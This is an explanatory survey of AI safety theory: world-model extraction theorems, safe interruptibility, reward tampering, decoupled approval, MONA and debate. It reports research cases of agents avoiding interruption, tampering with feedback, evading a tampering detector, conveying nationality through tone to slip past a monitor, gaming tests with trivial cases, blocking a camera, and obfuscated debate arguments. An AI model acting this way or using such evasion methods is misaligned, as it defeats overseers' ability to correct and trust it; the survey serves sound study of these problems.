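- The agent knows which change has happened but cannot retrain. This makes the task easier, so whatever the agent needs to know here it also needs when nobody tells it about the change.

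Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such environments, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model. Its probabilities P′ differ from the true probabilities P by at most

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where vᵢ is the value of a variable and paᵢ the values of its direct causes. The function γ is zero when δ is zero, and it grows linearly in δ while δ is small compared with the best achievable utility. The policies of an optimal agent therefore determine the exact model, including the arrows. If the agent has some regret, the weakest arrows may be missing. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average. A further theorem proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

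The proof works by varying a mixture of changes until the agent switches its decision. Suppose an agent predicts whether a machine will fail, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Left alone, the machine fails on 80% of runs, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer announces that an engineer will leave the machine alone with probability m and otherwise make failure impossible. The machine now fails with probability 0.8m, so an optimal agent predicts failure only when 0.8m is above 0.5, that is, when m is above 0.625. The observer sees the agent switch at 0.625 and divides 0.5 by 0.625 to get the failure rate, 0.8. To find out whether heat causes failures, the observer repeats the procedure with the machine forced hot and then forced cold, and checks whether the two failure rates differ.

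If regret can be as high as 0.1, the agent may make the worse prediction whenever that prediction is worse by no more than 0.1. The agent can then switch anywhere between m = 0.5625 and m = 0.6875, and the observer's estimate of the failure rate falls between 0.73 and 0.89. With a regret of 0.01, the estimate falls between 0.79 and 0.81.

One output reveals a surprising amount, including causal relations between variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To assess their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, and measured how the method's errors varied with the agent's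 regret.

No real agent copes with every local change to every variable. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably has to know only part of the causal model, but the theorem does not determine which part. The theorem also excludes any agent whose actions change the environment in ways that matter to its utility, the kind that most concerns safety researchers. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be dropped, since it mainly simplifies the proofs.

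### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that an agent acting on its environment must learn a model of that environment if it is sufficiently general. The agent does not have to handle changes to its environment, but it has to pursue many different goals in it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent system does not need an internal model because the world is its own best model. Many systems trained without an explicit model have since performed well, but the theorem implies that any sufficiently general ones learned a model anyway.

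The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined as sub-goals in a sequence, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

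Regret here is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent, not a loss of utility. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

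|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

For P = 0.3, depth n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068, so the estimate lies between about 0.23 and 0.37. Increasing n to 10,001 lowers the bound to 0.007. Keeping n at 101 and increasing δ to 0.5 raises it only to 0.092. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

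The proof gives an observer a way to extract the estimate by offering the agent a carefully chosen set of either-or goals. Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes (another invented example). The observer offers it this choice:

- raise the left arm, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times; or
- raise the right arm, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

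The first action reveals which option the robot is pursuing. There are 101 sub-goals, one for the arm and two for each of the 50 attempts. The robot has to return to the door after each attempt, but a good policy is certain to get back eventually because every state is reachable. The chance of success therefore depends only on how many times the door opens, which follows a binomial distribution.

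The observer asks again with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At k = 14, the door opens more than 14 times with probability 0.55, so an optimal robot raises its right arm. At k = 15, the door opens at most 15 times with probability 0.57, so it raises its left arm. The observer divides 15 by 50 and gets 0.30. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option is too much worse at both k = 14 and k = 15. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, which gives estimates from 0.28 to 0.32. The published bound is looser than this because it has to hold for every probability and depth. Repeating the exercise for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

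The result does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead, because such an agent only needs to rank its actions. To open the door at the next step, the robot has to know that pushing works better than kicking, but it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about any single transition probability can be inferred from a one-step policy, even an optimal one. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and the agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1. The either-or goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

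### A test in which the agent already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, trained ten agents for each amount, and used goals with depths from 10 to 600. At depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the error fell to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, then stopped falling. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment.

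Every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, so the low average errors are encouraging. But these agents planned with explicit world models, which they used to judge which side of an either-or goal was more likely. The extraction method had no access to those models, so the experiment shows that choices alone can reveal one. It is not evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would choose as consistently.

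Other researchers have since weakened the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe, although the estimates are worse for agents that randomise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, assumes only that regret is low on average and concludes that agents need both a world model and memory that works like beliefs. That assumption is much more realistic for a language model, which will almost certainly fail badly at some task.

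### What behaviour leaves open

The two theorems from Google DeepMind require extensive information about an agent's behaviour. The 2024 result uses the agent's policy under every local change, and the 2025 result uses its choices for long series of goals. An observer who has only watched an agent in ordinary use knows far less. A proof in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs a causal model that matches all the observed interactions but assigns the worst possible outcomes to the unobserved cases.

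An example with invented numbers shows how much uncertainty this can leave. An assistant works with a safety check on half the time. Its tasks end well 90% of the time with the check on and 20% of the time with it off. The check seems to help, but someone may have switched it on only for easy tasks. Its effect on the success rate is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 if the unobserved cases are filled in pessimistically, and 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 if they are filled in optimistically. Both models fit the observations perfectly, but an agent guided by the first would choose to work with the check off.

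Knowing what an agent believes also doesn't tell us how determined it is to reach a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of this on causal influence diagrams. Any behaviour maximises some utility function made up to fit it, so a careless measure would rate everything as perfectly goal-directed. The paper avoids this by considering only utility functions of variables other than the system's own actions, such as states of the world. It proves that rescaling the utility doesn't change the score and that the score is zero for variables the system cannot influence, but its experiments were small. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in real settings, and propose a simpler one based on whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions.

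*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) studies commercial models rather than diagrams. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has, so a model doesn't score badly because a task is too hard for it. It would score lower if, for instance, it measured blocks carefully when measuring was the whole task but carelessly when measuring was one step in building a tower. On four main tasks, most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

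This matters for the extraction theorem because it treats every failure alike. A model that knows how a door behaves but doesn't work out the better option has a high δ, so an observer would conclude that it knows less than it does. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate an agent's knowledge, for example when the agent plans badly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also criticises relying only on behavioural tests, because a lack of ability can look like a lack of purpose. It therefore combines them with probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The agent coped well with changes that kept the difficulty the same and with goals that required intermediate steps, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

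### How much a safety team could extract

Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the agent's environment, either to check a plan before the agent carries it out or to remove a bad incentive. Critics often object that nobody has such a model of the real world. Richens and colleagues reply that any sufficiently capable agent already contains one, and that this model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when supervisors need it most. They leave scalable methods for extracting the model to future work.

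The reply establishes that the information exists, but extracting it could take an enormous number of questions. The 20-state test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts per goal, an efficient search needs about six questions for each transition, or 12,000 in total. An environment with a million states and a thousand actions has 10¹⁵ transitions. An observer who knew which few outcomes each action could have would need far fewer questions, but would still need a list of the states. Nobody has such a list for the websites and offices where language model agents work. Neither of the Google DeepMind theorem papers reports extracting this information from a language model.

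Rare events are a worse problem for safety. If pushing the door has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, an optimal robot offered 50 attempts will bet on no alarms, because that happens 61% of the time. The observer's estimate is then zero. The observer has to offer 69 attempts to distinguish a 1% risk from no risk, and about 693,000 to detect a risk of one in a million. Richens and colleagues note that agents that are imperfect or have limited horizons don't need to learn unlikely transitions. An agent can therefore be very capable without knowing about the accidents its supervisors most want to predict.

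The main theorem also recovers the environment's true behaviour, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, and the same bound then applies to that model. This could help a supervisor find out where an agent is mistaken. But the new assumption presupposes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently. An agent that recognised the questions as a test and chose its answers strategically would violate the assumption, perhaps without the supervisor noticing. The method also gives the agent its goals, so it cannot reveal what the agent would pursue if left alone.

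The result is more immediately useful to interpretability researchers, who look for world models in a network's activations. Those activations produce the policy, so a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in them. The theorem does not show where the model is encoded or imply that the agent uses it to plan.

Developers can also use the theorem as a reason to build more capable agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, cites the 2025 theorem as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary". Richens and colleagues had already argued that the theorem favours systems with explicit world models. But it is equally consistent with training an agent on a wide range of goals and letting it learn a world model along the way.

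## From proofs about interruption and reward tampering to a training method

Before the world-model theorems, which concern what a trained agent must know, DeepMind researchers had begun formal work on the training itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. It may learn that it gets more reward by avoiding its human operators, or by interfering with its reward, than by doing its task. DeepMind researchers first studied this problem with proofs about small idealised environments, and by 2025 they were training language models with a method meant to prevent part of it.

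### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

In 2016, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of Oxford, described a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, carrying boxes yields an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. Its designers gave it the right rewards, but their interventions taught it to do the less important job. Another agent might learn from such interruptions to disable its off switch.

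Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. While it lasts, an interruption policy π_INT, such as "stop moving", replaces the agent's own policy π. After a history h, the agent's actual behaviour is the mixture

θ I(h) π_INT + (1 − θ I(h)) π.

Here I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. θ rises towards 1 over time but starts below it, because an agent that operators always stopped at the same point would never learn what lies beyond that point. An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some schedule for θ lets π become as good in the long run as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again.

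Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the algorithm moves the old estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ with the highest estimate
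- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

The discount γ, which is 0.5 in Orseau and Armstrong's example, makes later rewards count for less. The agent can stay put and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8, or move to a second state and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2. But operators sometimes interrupt the agent in the second state and force an action that earns 0. If they do so at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa's estimates include the forced actions, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's estimates are calculated from the best next action, whatever the operators forced, so its estimate for moving is still 2.

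The proof for Q-learning relies on an earlier result that the algorithm's estimates converge to the right values, whatever policy produced the experience, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore do no lasting harm if θ rises slowly enough for the agent to keep doing so. Sarsa needs one change to become safely interruptible. When an operator forces an action, the update must instead use an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself.

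"Safely Interruptible Agents" left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. Those methods include policy gradients, which DeepMind later used in its language-model experiments on reward hacking. A safely interruptible agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working, since it plans as though nobody will use the switch.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the question to any case where the executed action differs from the one the agent's policy specified, whether because a supervisor stepped in or because the agent had damaged itself. They analysed how common algorithms behave after long training. Some ignore the modifications, while others try to varying degrees to avoid modifications that lower their reward. Developers can therefore choose an algorithm that won't learn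 to get around their constraints.

### Tampering with the reward function or its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Suppose a program checks camera images and gives a cleaning robot a point for every clean room. The robot could tamper with the function by rewriting the program to award a thousand points for any image, or with the input by taping a photograph of a clean room over the camera.

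One remedy for the first problem is current reward function optimisation. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) credits the idea to Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. The agent learns a model of its environment and a model of the reward function, then chooses its policy using only those models. If the robot considers rewriting the program, it predicts that the rooms will be dirty. The current reward function gives that outcome no points, so the robot gains nothing from the rewrite.

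The same remedy doesn't help with the photograph, because the original program would still count it as a clean room. Preventing input tampering requires a reward that depends on the state of the room rather than on what the camera shows. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles for each type of tampering and conclude that, combined, the principles prevent both types from being instrumental goals.

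Much of this analysis assumes the analyst knows what function the agent maximises. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Everitt, pointed out that this may not be obvious from a learning algorithm's code. They found that two versions of their own algorithm, trained on the same feedback, settled on different behaviour. They therefore studied the updates an algorithm makes to a policy.

### Decoupled approval

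Decoupled approval replaces ordinary rewards with a supervisor's score for how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences. Since this score already accounts for the future, the agent learns only from the current score. An action could still raise its own score by tampering with the feedback, so at every step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

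In an invented example, an assistant can work, which the supervisor scores at 5, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. If the assistant learns from the score for the action it takes, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 5. If it instead draws the action it takes separately from the action it asks the supervisor about, and presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the score for either option. Working then averages 10 and pressing the button averages 5.

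The proof for policy gradients follows the same reasoning. If δ(s, k) is the true approval for the action k that the agent asks about, and c is the corruption, the update is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s).

The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely, and it averages to zero over the agent's own choices. Because the agent draws k independently of the action that causes c, the corruption also contributes zero on average, so the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering.

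The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. The proof would fail if an action raised only the scores for questions about that action. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that weaker guarantees could hold without it.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and its feedback is encoded as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change its own feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it did not penalise tampering.

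| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

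For Q-learning, most of the improvement came from short-sighted learning from approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 26%. Decoupling then halved the remaining tampering. The short-sighted agents tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but didn't seek them out.

The detector's failure is the more worrying result. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

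These experiments provide little evidence about human supervisors. The simulated supervisor was unusually accurate, and most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge one by one.

### How MONA changes the objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applied short-sighted learning from approval to language models. All seven authors were at Google DeepMind. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The paper focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself.

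An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chooses its action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

the immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later. MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer.

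One of the paper's tasks shows how this removes the incentive for a two-step hack. A model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that earns reward for passing them. The tests earn a separate reward for being correct, with a weight of one tenth. Suppose the model could write either thorough or trivial tests, both correct, and its code would pass 60% of the thorough ones or 100% of the trivial ones (both figures are invented). Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning gives thorough tests a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets earn 0.1 at the first step and the later reward for code has no effect on that step, so the model gains nothing by choosing trivial tests.

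Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a theorem about instrumental control incentives. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from the current action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has incentives to control all of those states and rewards. In MONA's diagram, later rewards do not count as utility for the current action, so the agent has incentives to control only the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof is only a few lines long because it applies the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*.

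MONA doesn't require the overseer to recognise a hack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious code, and a scanner that detects the code. If developers use the scanner's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks that is a better step. Debate, by contrast, is meant to help the overseer judge behaviour that it could not otherwise follow.

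The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step. It can also hack within one step, for example by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA is therefore useful only if developers can divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each environment, they gave both methods the same feedback, but the methods differed in how far back a reward could influence earlier actions.

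The programming environment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by instructing it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. A second copy of Gemini checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem.

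After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its only test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

In the loan environment, Gemini first summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched a simple comparison of income with expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

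MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's barely changed.

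An accident in one run suggests that the monitor did not drive the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone. They think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third environment is a small grid, usually four squares by four, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while MONA agents pushed in one box. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit. This is evidence that MONA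 does more than make an agent less likely to discover the trick.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, an unchanged copy of Gemini read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and applicants' nationality again affected the decisions.

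Farquhar and colleagues built all three environments to contain a multi-step hack, so the results don't show how common such hacks are in ordinary training. A fourth environment gave no clear result. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning auctions with low bids. The agents tried this and then went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

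### What MONA gives up

MONA almost by definition earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, the lost reward came entirely from using nationality, which MONA was meant to prevent. The loss is more serious when the agent could have found an excellent strategy that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move and might never have learned it.

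How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects perfect foresight, MONA finds the best policy for the task. If it instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, while imitation can do no better than the expert. In the camera experiments, when the researchers added noise to the approval, agents that learned from only one step ahead did the intended task less reliably. Letting them look a few steps further ahead restored performance, but letting them look too far ahead brought the hack back.

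Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A short-sighted agent can take the first step of a hack by accident if that step looks good by itself. Training might also give a model goals of its own, which it could pursue through multi-step hacks that were never rewarded. Richard Ngo raised a related objection to short-sighted training in 2020, which Farquhar and colleagues cite.

### MONA's debt to the earlier theory, and its use

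MONA's main theorem applies a result about causal influence diagrams from *Agent Incentives*, and Farquhar and colleagues thank Everitt for discussing how to use that framework. They describe the content recommender in *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA. They also cite the reward-tampering analysis and the paper on path-specific objectives, which Farquhar also led. Another method they cite is decoupled approval, which they call similar to MONA but dependent on stronger assumptions.

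The interruption work contributed much less. MONA cites neither of the two interruption papers, though the camera environment comes from a toy model Armstrong published in 2015. The idea of training an agent on approval also has an informal source, a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano. The theorem formalizes an argument that Farquhar and colleagues also give in words, so the citations are better evidence that theory helped them explain and check the method than that they needed theory to invent it.

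Before the MONA paper appeared, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan of Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that the causal work continued to inform safety measures that manage an agent's incentives, such as methods based on process supervision, which rewards the steps of a solution. MONA fits that description. Shah and colleagues did not say that any released model used such a measure.

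The MONA paper recommends against using the method on present systems, because their hacks are still fairly easy to detect and the harm they can do is limited. For current training, it warns that developers who reward a model for satisfying a monitor should not also propagate rewards back through the whole episode, unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

Eighteen months later, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still presented MONA as an alternative strategy that the team was exploring. It reports that the team had helped put probes against misuse into production and monitors into agents that Google uses internally, but it reports no such use of MONA. Google may have used the method without announcing it, but publicly the work is only known to have reached experimental training of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no confirmed use in a released model.

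## Debate theory at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Debate is meant for work that an overseer can't judge alone, even in the small steps that MONA requires. Two AI systems argue against each other, and each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. The paper contained one short theorem and one small experiment. Most of the later theory is an attempt to repair an assumption in that theorem.

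### The game and its judge

Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks a winner. Developers would train the agents by having them play each other, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaZero. After training, an agent can give its answer without a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Where it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

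"AI safety via debate" gives an informal example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument instead of covering all the merits of both places, and an agent who abandons its line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

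Counting prime numbers shows more exactly why one line can be enough. There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. The rules make her divide her total between the two halves of the range, Bob says which half contains a lie, and they repeat this until one number is left:

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob disputes the upper half.
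2. She claims one from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, where there is only 13. Bob disputes the upper half again.
3. She claims one from 12 to 13, which is true, and one from 14 to 15, where there are none. Bob disputes that.
4. She claims that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the lie somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is always false. The judge checked only one of the tree's 16 leaves. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take 1,000 steps. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

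### What the PSPACE theorem proves

Computer scientists treat an algorithm as roughly practical if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems such an algorithm can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions one can check. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can test the numbers one at a time and remember only the current number and the running total. Perfect play in Go is also in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

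Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debaters reach the right answer in polynomially many turns. The proof uses a textbook result that any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE has an equivalent of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where H is a polynomial-time test. In words, there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, after which H gives the answer yes. If Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and the other even-numbered moves, Bob chooses the rest, and H is the judge, then Alice can force a win exactly when the true answer is yes. With only one move the judge is checking a solution, which gives NP. Every further turn allows harder questions.

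Irving and colleagues present the link between debate and PSPACE as an analogy. They don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, and a human judge is not a polynomial-time algorithm. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, the main limit is the debaters' ability, and that nobody knows whether people are above that threshold.

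### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models were too weak for natural-language debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that never received the whole image and that they had trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels.

Two players saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. Both players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

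| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest player's wins if the liar must name one digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because the liar won an image if any of the nine wrong digits could fool the judge. Much of the improvement comes from making the liar name a digit in advance. Most of the lies that still worked claimed that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let the honest player reveal only bright pixels, so it couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a line.

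Both players could test possible moves on the judge before making them, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters who have to predict what a judge will think.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could work this out by counting. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

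In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled hiring Beth Barnes into OpenAI, where she had human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She was still a researcher there when Daniel Filan interviewed her for the podcast AXRP (2021). Whenever dishonest debaters found a trick, Barnes and her colleagues changed the rules. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. In theory, cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

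In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick that the team had found but couldn't stop, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many parts so that at least one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but nobody has announced what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and offers two subclaims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof behind the quick test contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge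 sees a long argument that one debater says must be wrong somewhere, but no step looks wrong.

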